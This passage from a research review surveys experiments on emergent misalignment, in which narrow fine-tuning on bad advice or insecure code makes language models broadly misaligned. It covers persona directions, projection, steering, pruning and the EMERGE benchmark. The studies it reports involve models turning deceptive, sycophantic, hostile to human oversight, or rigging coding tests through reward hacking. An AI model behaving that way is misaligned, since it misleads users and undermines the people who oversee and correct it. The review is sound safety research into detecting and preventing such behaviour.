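The main experiment removes the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning. At layers 18, 24 and 30 of the model's 48, Nadaf replaced each activation $h$ with

$$h-QQ^\top h,$$

where the columns of $Q$ are up to four persona directions extracted at that layer. If the only direction were $(1,0)$, an activation of $(3,4)$ would become $(0,4)$. Later layers then receive nothing along these directions, and no gradient flows back through them. The projection is switched off before testing, so the test measures what the weights have learned.

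After ordinary fine-tuning on risky financial advice, 27.7% of the model's answers to 83 prompts were misaligned. Removing the persona subspace during training reduced this to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same dimension gave 27.5%. Removing the persona subspace also prevented misalignment from training on extreme-sports advice, where the ordinary rate was 25.9%. Over two passes through the financial data, it reduced the rate from 25.3% to 0.02%. The effect was no weaker when the persona directions were first made perpendicular to the assistant direction, so the method doesn't work merely by interfering with the assistant character.

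This is the stricter test needed after the experiment by Grant and colleagues. It also cancels indirect movement along the persona directions, which may be why it prevented misalignment and theirs did not. The two studies also differ in model, data and number of directions, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

However, the projected model did not learn the narrow behaviour either. The ordinary fine-tuned model gave bad answers to 90% of financial questions and the projected model gave none, so the projected model had no bad behaviour to generalise. By contrast, the narrow model that Soligo and colleagues trained still gave bad medical advice but was not generally misaligned. Nadaf's result shows that harmful training depends on the subspace, but not that generalisation in particular does.

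Nadaf suggests that a reckless financial adviser is already one form of the harmful character. If so, removing that character would also remove the adviser. The projection might also remove the model's ability to represent bad characters of any kind. A model fine-tuned on harmless data under the same projection scored 100% on its narrow task, but that score used the same alignment scale as the main result, so any well-behaved model would have passed, whether or not it had learned the task.

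The near-identical rates of 27.7% and 27.5% also make the random control look stronger than it is. A random four-dimensional subspace contains less than 0.1% of a typical activation's squared length, while the persona subspace contains a much larger share. Removing other directions that the model uses just as heavily might also disrupt the training. Nadaf did not test this, and used only one random subspace.

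### Adding the subspace, and removing it afterwards

Nadaf also steered the original model, without fine-tuning, using the leading persona direction at the same three layers, with strength measured as a fraction of a typical activation's length. The share of misaligned answers was 5.6% at strength 0.2, 19.8% at 0.25, and 45.4% at 0.3, well above the rate after fine-tuning. Nearly all of these answers were coherent. A random vector of the same length produced no misaligned answers at these strengths. At 0.5, fewer than 5% of the answers with the persona direction were coherent.

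This has the usual limits of steering evidence, but the direction can't be a by-product of misalignment, because it came from a model that had not been fine-tuned, reading identical text. But the two experiments don't test quite the same thing, because the projection removed up to four directions at each layer and steering used only one of them.

Projecting the subspace out of a model that was already misaligned had a much smaller effect. The rate fell from 27.9% to 17.7%, while projecting out a random subspace made no difference. After training, much of the misalignment may affect the model's answers without passing through this subspace, or the projection may work less well.

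### Why the weight changes can lie elsewhere

Training might move activations along the persona directions by changing the weights that write into them. Nadaf tested this by fine-tuning only the matrices that add their output to the running activations, and removing the persona component from every update. Misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% when the component was left in, and the model still learned the financial behaviour.

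A short calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose a matrix $W$ receives an activation $x$ and contributes $v\cdot Wx$ along a persona direction $v$. The filter guarantees that an update $\Delta W$ adds nothing along $v$. But updates in earlier layers change the input to $x+\Delta x$, which adds

$$v\cdot W\Delta x$$

through the original weights. Training can therefore move activations in a direction that none of its updates writes into.

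Keeping only the persona component of each update reduced misalignment to 11.5%, but it also reduced bad financial answers from 80% to 51%. The persona component can therefore produce some misalignment by itself, though training can also produce misalignment without it. These runs trained fewer matrices than the main experiment, so they aren't an exact test of moving the same projection from activations to weights.

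Attempts to remove the disposition by editing weights also failed. In three published misaligned models, the persona component made up only 0.3% of the weight change, and subtracting it did not selectively reduce misalignment. Another edit removed a direction intended to capture general misalignment but not the ability to portray a bad character. It reduced that ability at least as much as it reduced misalignment.

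In a third attempt, Nadaf edited the untouched model so that six matrices could no longer write into the persona subspace. Steering still began to favour misaligned answers at the same strength as before, and when the persona directions were extracted again, about 97% of them lay inside the cleared subspace. These results are not very surprising, because steering adds the vector directly to the activations and the edit left all the other layers free to write into the subspace. All three edits also relied on the same method of translating activation directions into weights, and Nadaf measured only the probabilities of fixed answers, not answers the models wrote. Their failure is therefore weak evidence about whether better edits could work.

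Nadaf then looked for the weight directions that training does use, by finding eight directions common to the weight changes of the three misaligned models. If persona directions were unusually flat, training could move along them without affecting much else. To test for this, Nadaf moved the weights a distance $\varepsilon$ along each direction and measured the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, which near the starting point grows as

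$$D_{\text{KL}}\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\beta}.$$

An ordinary valley has $\beta=2$, and a flatter one has a higher value. The measured value was 2.001 for the persona directions and 2.002 for random ones, so the persona directions aren't flat in this sense. Their total curvature was about seven times that of the random directions, so small movements along them change the model's predictions unusually strongly. The broad solution that Soligo and colleagues found behaves similarly.

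However, these eight directions come from misaligned models, not from the model before fine-tuning. Directions taken from harmless fine-tuning might be just as stiff, and Nadaf did not measure how closely the weight directions match the activation subspace. Blocking changes along the eight directions during fine-tuning lowered the misalignment margin by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for random directions. It also cut the margin for portraying a bad character on request from 9.3 to 3.5, so this method, like the others known to suppress the broad change in this model, suppresses something we may want to keep.

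### Does the model infer a character?

Nadaf interprets the subspace as a representation of who is writing. On this interpretation, bad advice is evidence that the writer is reckless, and a reckless writer would behave badly on other subjects too. The rival explanation is that misalignment accumulates from many gradient steps that happen to affect other behaviours, without changing how the model represents the writer.

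One experiment tested whether the model infers a character by spreading a fixed amount of bad data over several domains. If it does, bad behaviour in four domains should be stronger evidence of that character than bad behaviour in one. Training on four domains together raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by about 13 units more than combining four separately trained adapters did. But when the measure also included the aligned answers, the difference was about −9. Among answers the models wrote, misalignment was 26.9% with four domains and averaged 15.4% with one, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment doesn't settle whether the model infers a character.

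### Projecting out a direction and steering away from it

All of these results come from one independent researcher studying one model, so related experiments by others are valuable. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, used other sizes of the same Qwen2.5 family. They computed their direction from models that fine-tuning had already misaligned, by subtracting a model's average activations on aligned answers from its average activations on misaligned answers.

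They projected this direction out while training a LoRA adapter on insecure code in the 32-billion-parameter model. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, but only to 4.4% when they projected out a random direction instead. Of the model's coherent code, 8.0% was still insecure, compared with 10.4% under the random projection. The broad change shrank while the narrow behaviour largely survived, a result missing from Nadaf's experiment. However, this result comes from a single training run, and the rates were low throughout. The training data may explain part of the difference from Nadaf's experiment, since writing insecure code probably depends less on playing a reckless character than giving reckless advice does.

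Casademunt and colleagues introduced this kind of projection in 2025 as concept ablation fine-tuning. According to Drake and Eberstadt, it reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and sixfold in a Mistral model. Casademunt and colleagues looked for candidate directions with principal components or a sparse autoencoder, then interpreted them and chose which to remove. Nadaf notes that removing the leading components without interpreting them prevented misalignment but destroyed performance on the intended task. The method finds its directions in a model that is already misaligned, so it can't show that they existed before fine-tuning. But it extends the evidence to a second model family, and it suggests that choosing directions carefully can preserve performance on the intended task. Adding 100 harmless examples to the training data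 worked as well as the projection.

Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from a persona direction while training all its weights on bad medical advice. Over three sets of runs, this raised average misalignment from 24.2% to 49.7%, while using random directions instead gave 15.5–19.4%.

| Intervention | Stage | Training data | Ordinary rate | With intervention | Random control |
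|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadaf: projection | During training | Financial advice | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Nadaf: projection | After training | Published misaligned model | 27.9% | 17.7% | 28.2% |
| Drake and Eberstadt: projection | During training | Insecure code | 4.75% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Drake and Eberstadt: projection | After training | Medical advice | 21.4% | 9.8% | About 22% |
| Drake and Eberstadt: steering away | During training | Medical advice | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5–19.4% |

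The studies used different questions and judges, so the rates are comparable only within a row.

Preventative steering explains the reversal. Suppose the training data favours a shift of 5 units along the persona direction. If we subtract 4 units throughout training, the weights have to produce a shift of 9 to reach the same point, and all 9 remain when we stop steering. Projection doesn't have this effect, because it sets the component to zero however large the weights make it. The reversal is still good evidence that training on medical advice involves the direction.

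Nadaf attributes the contrast with projection entirely to the difference between the two operations, but Drake and Eberstadt, in their work on medical advice, applied projection after training and to a larger model. Applying projection to the same 7-billion-parameter model during training would be a fairer comparison.

Drake and Eberstadt also steered the model towards the persona while training it on code, and saw no broad misalignment. They conclude that steering a model along this direction isn't enough for training to install the behaviour. But this is the same operation as preventative steering, so we would expect no misalignment.

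Penalizing changes along persona directions is less reliable than projecting the directions out. Nadaf cites *Persona Vectors*, where a penalty on changes along a trait's vector failed because the model came to represent the trait along other directions. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), a penalty on misalignment latents worked at first, but misalignment returned during a second pass through the data. If other directions can substitute this easily, the broad change may depend more on a region of activation space than on any one direction. That would also help explain why removing several directions worked so well in Nadaf's experiment.

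### When training does not use the persona

The broad change also depends on how many weights training can alter. Drake and Eberstadt found that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time after LoRA training on insecure code, but 0.3% of the time after training all the weights on the same data. In a separate comparison of adapters, the rate fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64.

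The activations followed a similar pattern. The cosine between their overall shift and the persona direction was 0.17 at rank 1 and 0.05 at rank 64. When all the weights were trained, it was −0.10, so the activations moved slightly away from the persona. Training all the weights on secure code had much the same effect, so this movement isn't specific to insecure code.

Drake and Eberstadt propose that training a small adapter can't easily produce a narrow solution for writing insecure code, so it uses the persona as a shortcut. In the original model, adding the persona direction reduced the loss on insecure code more than the loss on secure code, and a random direction did almost nothing. Once training had updated all the weights, the persona direction no longer helped, presumably because the model had learned a narrow solution. This agrees with the argument that a solution's simplicity depends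 on what the model already represents. On this account, it also depends on which changes the training method allows.

The explanation has clear exceptions. Adapters of every rank produced little misalignment in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models. Bad medical advice produced about 22% misaligned answers in the 32-billion-parameter model even when training could change all its weights. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that fitting harmful advice leads more directly to general misbehaviour than fitting insecure code does, but their geometric measure of this link was weak.

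Ranking four datasets by how much the persona direction reduced the loss gave the same order as ranking them by how much misalignment they caused, from insecure code (the least) to medical advice (the most). But these measurements came from models already trained on each dataset, so the ranking was not a prediction made in advance.

### Where the directions come from

Nadaf's model had already been through chat training, so the persona subspace could come from that stage or from pretraining. Drake and Eberstadt found some evidence for pretraining. In the base model, a persona direction separated misaligned from aligned answers with a score of about 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. This does not show that the direction can produce such answers, and steering along it mostly made the base model's text incoherent.

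They also took a direction from one fine-tuned model and added it to another model that shared only its pretraining. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Even so, they don't claim that the direction comes purely from human writing, because recent pretraining data may include text written by chat models.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the kind of text behind such directions. They fine-tuned four open chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on harmful and harmless advice, and used existing sparse autoencoders to find latents that were more active after the harmful training. Of the 126 latents they chose for steering, 25 could produce coherent misaligned answers. Steering with the strongest, a latent in Gemma 3 27B for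 requests to adopt an "uncensored" or evil character, produced such answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Randomly chosen latents from the same pool almost never produced them.

The group then ran one million web documents through the models and ranked them by each latent's average activation. The documents came from an open pretraining collection because the models' own training data isn't public. Documents that strongly activated the latents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and coercive control, and text about getting around restrictions. Irony and mockery on many subjects activated latents related to sarcasm. Much of this text came from blogs, opinion pieces and fan sites. Not all of it was harmful; first-person accounts of abuse, for example, could activate latents for domination.

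A document can activate a latent without having helped to create it, so Vetter and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on the top 1,000 documents for each of 23 latents. The latent's activation rose as expected in 21 cases, but the resulting text often resembled a web page more than an answer.

For three of the latents, they turned the documents into question-and-answer pairs. One version kept the human-written content as the answer, removing only web clutter. Training on this version produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, in a model whose answers were incoherent 32% of the time. For the other version, GPT-4o-mini wrote a new question and answer based on each document. Training on these pairs produced up to 10.8% misaligned answers, with few incoherent ones. Pairs based on documents for one Gemma model's latent also produced misaligned answers in the other Gemma model.

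Human-written text did not reliably cause emergent misalignment by itself, even when the researchers selected it for activating the right latents. The content still made a difference in Gemma 3, where pairs generated from the selected documents produced 10.4% misaligned answers, compared with 4.0% for pairs generated from random ones. It is unclear whether the human-written versions failed because people wrote them or because they didn't read like an assistant's replies. Human-written harmful answers to real questions would help separate these explanations. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the assistant role, which would explain why a description of a villain has less effect than an answer in a villain's voice.

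Adding or removing such documents in pretraining would test their role more directly, but the group lacked the computing budget. According to Nadaf, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared models trained on four versions of pretraining data. All of them became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including the one that had been least misaligned beforehand. If the directions come from pretraining text, the relevant patterns may be too widespread for modest filtering to remove.

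## Do different trainings use the same direction or several?

Training a model on insecure code, bad medical advice or risky financial advice can make it broadly misaligned. These trainings might all move the model's activations along one shared direction, or each might use its own. If they share one, developers could deal with misalignment as a whole by monitoring or removing that direction. *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* points out that if there are several, developers would have to handle each kind of misbehaviour separately and could never be sure they had found them all.

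### Measuring similarity

The usual measure is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 for directions that coincide, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. The overlap that Nadaf calculated between persona subspaces extends this idea to several dimensions. For two single directions it equals the squared cosine, so a cosine of 0.77 is an overlap of 0.59, and a cosine of 0.24 is an overlap of only 0.06.

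The cosine between two directions is hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce. Two random directions often point roughly the same way in two dimensions, but rarely do in thousands. In $d$ dimensions, their cosine averages zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$, which is about 0.014 for 5,120 dimensions. A cosine of 0.1 would then be far beyond chance, even though the overlap, measured by the squared cosine, is only 1%.

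Weight changes have so many dimensions that two of them can be far more similar than chance would predict and still have very little in common. *Mostly Reading* (2026) compares 150 LoRA adapters trained on different documents. The average cosine between them was 0.0066, whereas random updates of the same shape would typically be within 0.00002 of zero. Even the least similar pair was 192 standard deviations above zero, but the adapters were still almost at right angles to one another.

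Activations have the opposite problem, because a component unrelated to misalignment can produce a high cosine. The vectors $(10,1,0)$ and $(10,0,1)$ have a cosine of 0.99. If the first component represented something that any fine-tuning changes, such as reply length, the parts specific to each training would still be at right angles. A better baseline is a set of directions from harmless trainings. Testing whether a direction from one model changes the behaviour of another is better still.

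### The case for a shared direction

Soligo, Turner and colleagues ran this test in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. They computed a direction in a misaligned 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by subtracting its average activation on aligned answers from its average activation on misaligned ones. According to Nadaf's summary of their figures, directions from models trained on different datasets had cosines above 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing the direction from a model's activations cut its misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, and removing the same direction from other fine-tuned models cut their misalignment by 90% and 78%. These reductions are stronger evidence than the cosines, because removing a direction that only reflected a side effect of fine-tuning would be unlikely to produce them. But every model was a low-rank fine-tune of the same released model,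 so the comparison covers different datasets but not different base models.

Weight changes can shift activations along this direction without pointing along it themselves. A rank-1 adapter wrote into a single direction whose cosine with the misalignment direction was just 0.04, and removing the misalignment direction from the adapter's update reduced misaligned answers only from 17% to 13%. In later layers, however, the cosine between the adapter's effect and the misalignment direction rose to 0.42, apparently because those layers turn the effect into movement along the shared direction. This fits Nadaf's finding that training can move activations along persona directions even when none of its updates writes into them.

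The agreement also extends to other kinds of advice. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six datasets and compared each model's average activations on harmful and harmless replies. The resulting directions for medical, financial and sports advice had cosines of 0.65–0.81 with one another, and the medical direction had cosines of 0.70–0.72 with the legal and security directions. These similar directions did not lead the models to describe themselves in the same way. The legal and security models described themselves as aligned, while the medical model identified with a description of a misaligned AI.

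In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on medical, financial and sports advice. They then ranked each model's attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. To score a head, they copied its output from the misaligned model into the original and measured how far this moved the activations at layer 23 towards misalignment. The same three heads were in the top five for all three models. If each top five were chosen at random from the 368 candidates, the chance of all three having even one head in common would be about 1 in 1,000.

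The researchers then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Moving the outputs of the three shared heads from one misaligned model to another also recovered, on average, between 59% and 119% of the effect that the second model's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers. But these tests used nine prompts and one training run per dataset. The method also makes the three directions more likely to agree, because they all came from activations on the same 50 pairs of answers, which the medical model had written.

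Arturi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior*, found that the weight changes from different harmful datasets lie in overlapping subspaces. Such overlap also occurs without any misalignment. In *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), adapters trained on different datasets had an average cosine similarity of 0.034, compared with averages of 0.26–0.57 for adapters trained on the same dataset when other parts of the training varied. Harmful advice datasets resemble one another in style as well as in harmfulness, so the right comparison is with harmless advice in the same style.

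### Weights that several kinds of harm depend on

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, tested weights by removing them. They collected harmful replies from jailbroken models and gave each weight $W$ the score

$$I(W)=W\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W},$$

where $L$ is the loss on those replies. Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by about $-I(W)$. If a weight of 0.5 has a gradient of −0.2, its score is −0.1, and removing it makes the harmful replies harder to produce by about 0.1. The researchers removed the weights with the most negative scores, except for those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

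Removing 0.0005–0.001% of the weights (70,000 to 140,000 in a model with 14 billion) sharply reduced harmful replies under several jailbreaks, with little loss of general ability. Removing weights chosen using only malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. To keep the categories separate, the team excluded requests that fell into more than one, such as a request for malware that steals personal data. The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were harmful.

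This is good evidence that different kinds of harmful content depend on some of the same weights. But the sharing may come from safety training rather than from a character learned in pretraining. The harmful weights were much easier to separate from useful ones in models with alignment training than in the corresponding pretrained models. In a series of OLMo checkpoints, a separation that went beyond refusal appeared only once the model began training to prefer aligned replies over misaligned ones. Training a model to refuse both malware and hate speech could itself lead it to use the same weights for both.

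Producing harmful content on request also differs from emergent misalignment. When Orgad and colleagues removed the weights for harmful content and then fine-tuned on bad advice, misalignment fell only occasionally. They got better results when they used a fine-tuned model's bad replies to choose which weights to remove from the original model before fine-tuning. This reduced misalignment outside the training domain in all three models they tested. Removing weights chosen using one kind of bad advice usually also reduced the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on another kind.

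The pruned models still learned to give bad advice in the training domain about as well as unpruned ones, so the broad change depended on weights that the narrow change didn't need. This addresses the main weakness of Nadaf's projection experiment, in which the model learned neither the narrow behaviour nor the broad one. Pruning had some side effects, including a marked loss of coding ability in one model after weights chosen using sports advice were removed. All the training data was advice, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect of training on insecure code depends on the same weights.

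### Advice and code

Li and colleagues extracted misalignment directions by the same general method as Soligo and colleagues, but compared them across models trained on a wider range of data. One dataset consisted of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on such tastes can also cause emergent misalignment. They also rewrote some of the data in another format while keeping its content. In the code version of the tastes dataset, the user asks for a function that returns the assistant's favourite kind of music, and the function returns the recorder solos.

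| Model | First dataset | Second dataset | Mean cosine | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice | Financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo | Medical advice | Insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo | Financial advice | Insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen | Medical advice | Unpopular tastes | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | Medical advice | Medical advice written as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
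| Qwen | Medical advice | Unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

The direction learned from medical advice is closer to the one learned from harmless remarks about music than to the one learned from the same medical advice written as code. Format seems to matter at least as much as content, which fits the group's earlier result that writing the data as code roughly halved the misalignment it caused. If format explains the low cosine similarities, two code datasets should produce similar directions, but the group compared code datasets only with conversational ones.

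In an Olmo model that had become misaligned through medical advice, removing the model's own misalignment direction at layer 32 reduced misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%. Removing the insecure-code direction instead raised them to 15.28%, so the two directions were not interchangeable in this model.

The increase is puzzling if the code direction is irrelevant to the medical model, since removing an irrelevant direction should change little. Perhaps the model's activations had a negative value along the code direction. If the value was −3, removing the direction would set it to 0, which has the same effect as steering 3 units towards misalignment. The code direction would then influence misalignment in both models, even though it isn't the direction that medical training used. Alternatively, the removal may have disrupted the model in a general way, and removing a random direction for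 comparison would help rule this out. The result comes from only one model and one layer.

### Fine-tuning compared with an evil prompt

Li and colleagues also argue against the idea of a single evil persona, based on their finding that fine-tuned models behave worse on prompts closer to the training data. To check whether any evil model would show this pattern, they made the original models evil without fine-tuning, with either a system prompt or eight examples of evil answers. They then measured the correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and how evil the response was, using 2,000 user prompts. The correlation averaged −0.75 across four models fine-tuned on insecure code, −0.08 with the evil system prompt and +0.43 with the example answers.

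The averages don't show how much the models differed. With the evil system prompt, the correlation ranged from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma, and Olmo's correlation was almost the same as after fine-tuning (−0.65). The comparison is evidence against a persona that is equally strong across all prompts, but the persona account doesn't require one. Fine-tuning could make the model adopt a bad persona mainly on prompts like those in the training data and shift it less on others.

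When the group added a few random tokens to the end of standard questions, scores for versions of the same question varied by 50 points or more out of 100. Distance predicted almost none of this variation. A misalignment direction of the type Soligo and colleagues used predicted it well in one model (a correlation of 0.69), weakly in another (0.34) and not at all in a third (−0.06).

A direction that they fitted to the purpose did better. For each fine-tuned model, they looked for a vector $v$ such that

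$$(x-\mu)\cdot v$$

predicts how evil the model's answer to a prompt will be. Here $x$ is the original model's activation for that prompt and $\mu$ is its average activation on the training data. The fitted directions gave correlations of 0.53 to 0.75 on the questions with random tokens. A single direction can therefore be useful for predicting misalignment, even if researchers have to find a new one for each fine-tuned model.

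In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find a related pattern in individual features of Gemma, Llama and gpt-oss models. Features tied to data that causes misalignment lay closer to features for harmful behaviour than features tied to other data did. Removing the training examples nearest to the toxic features reduced misalignment by 34.5%, substantially more than removing examples at random. The superposition explanation predicts these results, which also suggest that training on different datasets could produce harmful behaviour through different neighbouring features.

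### A draft study with three clusters

Hunter goes furthest in claiming that the directions are separate, in a late draft posted on LessWrong that still needed cleaning up. Hunter compared steering vectors from six misaligned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which came from three research groups. The vectors formed three clusters. Those from two separately trained medical models had a cosine similarity of 0.85, and those from the finance and sports models had 0.75. The third cluster, which paired profane replies with openly malicious ones, was looser, at 0.41.

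Cosines between clusters were near zero or negative. The average medical vector was 100° from the average vector of the profane and malicious models, which Hunter takes as evidence of independent mechanisms. But medical advice and profanity had a cosine of −0.235, whereas random directions in this model's 4,096 dimensions would have cosines within a few hundredths of zero. These two vectors aren't quite independent, because they partly oppose each other and so must share some axis.

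The vectors affected one another's models despite the angles between them. Hunter's profane and malicious vectors were 57–64% effective on the medical, financial and sports models, while the medical, financial and sports vectors were 12–15% effective on the profane and malicious models. This is more evidence that different directions can have similar effects, though the models were misaligned before steering.

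Hunter's separation of medical advice from finance and sports calls for particular caution. Weckauff and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Soligo and colleagues all found high cosines between models trained on different kinds of advice. Hunter took each vector from the layer where it steered best, and these layers varied slightly. Different layers may represent the same property along different directions, so comparing across layers could make similar trainings look unrelated. Most conditions also had only one training run.

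### How far do the findings conflict?

Much of the disagreement comes from studying different data. Soligo and colleagues, Haseeb and Tahir, and Orgad and colleagues found agreement between the directions from different trainings on bad advice. Li and colleagues also found this agreement for bad advice, but not for code. Trainings on bad advice could therefore share one direction while training on insecure code uses another.

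There is also a plausible reason for format to matter. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning tends to shift activations in broadly shared directions, which they attribute to the training replies. They suggest that without sufficiently varied and distinguishable examples, a model fails to learn when not to shift in those directions. If so, training on confident prose advice would shift activations in similar directions whatever the subject, and training on Python functions would shift them in different ones. But format can't explain everything. The direction for medical advice has a cosine of 0.46 with the direction for its code version, while the directions for medical advice and profane replies are partly opposite, even though both are conversational.

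Different directions could also converge later in the network. Suppose a later layer responds to $h_1+h_2$, the sum of two components of an activation. The directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have a cosine of zero, but a push along either has the same effect on that layer. The rank-1 adapter seems to work similarly, since its cosine with the misalignment direction rises from 0.04 to 0.42 in later layers. This explanation fits insecure code less well. If the code direction fed into the direction for medical advice, their cosine should rise in later layers too, but in Olmo it stayed between −0.10 and 0.02 throughout.

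How the directions were extracted may also explain some of the difference, because these directions, like persona vectors, capture anything that differs consistently between the two sets of answers. If an insecure-code model answers ordinary questions with code more often in one set than in the other, its direction will partly encode the difference between code and prose. In the untouched Qwen model, by contrast, Nadaf used identical answers in both readings, and the persona subspace for code overlapped substantially with those for advice.

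Noise can also lower cosines, particularly when a model gives few misaligned answers to average. If each estimate contains random error equal in length to the true direction, the measured cosine will be about half the real one, so 0.8 would appear as 0.4. But random error pulls cosines towards zero, so noise alone can't explain why the cosine between the directions for medical advice and for tastes written as code was negative at every layer.

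The results suggest that several kinds of bad advice share a direction, but that no single direction serves every harmful dataset. They fit a group of related directions better than one universal direction or a set of unrelated ones. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found several latents in GPT-4o tied to different kinds of misbehaviour.

### An experiment that would decide

To settle whether content or format causes the low cosines, researchers could fine-tune one base model on insecure code, bad medical advice and harmless data, with each written both as advice and as code, and with several runs per version. They would then extract the directions at the same layers from activations on one fixed set of answers, so that differences in wording could not affect the comparison. If format is responsible, the direction from insecure code should be similar to the one from medical advice written as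 code, and much less similar to the one from insecure code rewritten as advice. The harmless runs would show how much similarity a shared format produces without harmful content.

Different directions can have the same effect, so comparing them by cosine similarity would not be enough. Researchers would also need to remove the direction found in one training from the activations during another, then measure both the narrow behaviour and the broad one. If insecure code and medical advice share a mechanism, removing the code direction while training on medical advice should prevent most of the broad misalignment, and vice versa. If the mechanisms are separate, removing each direction should protect only against its own kind of data. Removing a harmless direction that accounts for as much of the activations would show whether the protection comes from general disruption. Partial protection in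 both cases would be the clearest sign of a group of related directions.

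## How closely do the traits change together?

If fine-tuning on harmful data mainly moved a model along one shared direction, a single number would predict how much each trait changed. To test this, researchers have to measure several traits separately in many fine-tuned models.

For the EMERGE benchmark in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, including insecure code, wrong advice on subjects from cars to law, and openly evil replies. They then tested the 104 resulting models for eight behaviours: hallucination, sycophancy, deception, discrimination, abusive content, dangerous content such as help with cybercrime, "anti-human" sentiment such as hostility to human oversight, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

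### Measuring each behaviour separately

EMERGE has 3,202 test prompts, about 400 per behaviour, which the team collected from existing benchmarks. Each model answers each prompt ten times. Two judge models from different developers then score each answer only for the behaviour that its prompt tests. If a model $M$ shows behaviour $b$ at a rate $r_b(M)$ before fine-tuning and $r_b(M')$ afterwards, the shift is

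$$\Delta_b=\frac{r_b(M')-r_b(M)}{1-r_b(M)}.$$

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now shows the behaviour every time. Because of the denominator, the same rise produces a much larger shift when a behaviour is already common. Gemma-4-31B gave deceptive answers to 70.3% of the deception prompts before any fine-tuning, so an average rise of 12.3 percentage points counts as a shift of 0.425. The same rise from a starting rate of 2% would count as 0.13.

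The team excluded test prompts on the same subject as the training data, so a model trained on insecure code was never tested on requests for malware. For 12 of the 13 datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good replies. The average shift was 0.233 after harmful training and −0.023 in the controls, so the bad replies caused the change, rather than the subject or the extra training. The control for insecure code, secure code, is looser because the two datasets share less than 5% of their prompts. One model, Ministral-3-14B, shifted by 0.275 after training on secure code, so some of its change after training on insecure code may come from coding data in general.

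### What a single misalignment rate captures

Most studies report the share of misaligned answers to the eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected, or to those eight plus their 48 pre-registered ones. Domingues and colleagues tested their 104 models on both sets. The rank correlation with a model's average shift across behaviours was 0.84 for the eight-question rate and 0.90 for the 56-question rate, so either rate alone is a good measure of the overall size of the change.

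The eight-question rate is much worse at showing which behaviours changed. It left 40.5% of the variance in the models' profiles unexplained. It accounted for 79% of the variance in anti-human sentiment, but only 43% for sycophancy and 28% for deception. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The largest difference in each pair had a median of 0.28, compared with 0.07 when the team measured the same model twice on resampled prompts.

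Within each of these pairs, the average shifts differed by a median of only 0.041. A gap of 0.28 in one behaviour, with the other seven equal, would change the average by 0.035, so the typical mismatch seems to come from a single behaviour. Of the pairs with a gap above 0.20, 63% had their largest gap in deception and 21% in discrimination.

Some of this mismatch probably arises because the eight questions miss small changes, which would leave variance unexplained even if all the traits moved together. The 104 models form 5,356 pairs, and a quarter of those pairs have identical rates, which would be unlikely unless many models scored zero. Averaged over the eight models, the score on the eight questions was 0.00 for insecure code, although discrimination rose by 0.18. The score was also 0.00 for a dataset of wrong mathematics, although deception shifted by 0.31.

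Reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored, can also have effects that a zero score doesn't show, as with the GPT-4o model that Wang and colleagues trained to rig coding tests. Domingues and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and others (2025) in which reward hacking led to broad misalignment during production reinforcement learning. None of the 104 EMERGE runs used reinforcement learning, so the benchmark results apply only to models that learn from example replies.

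### How many dimensions the changes have

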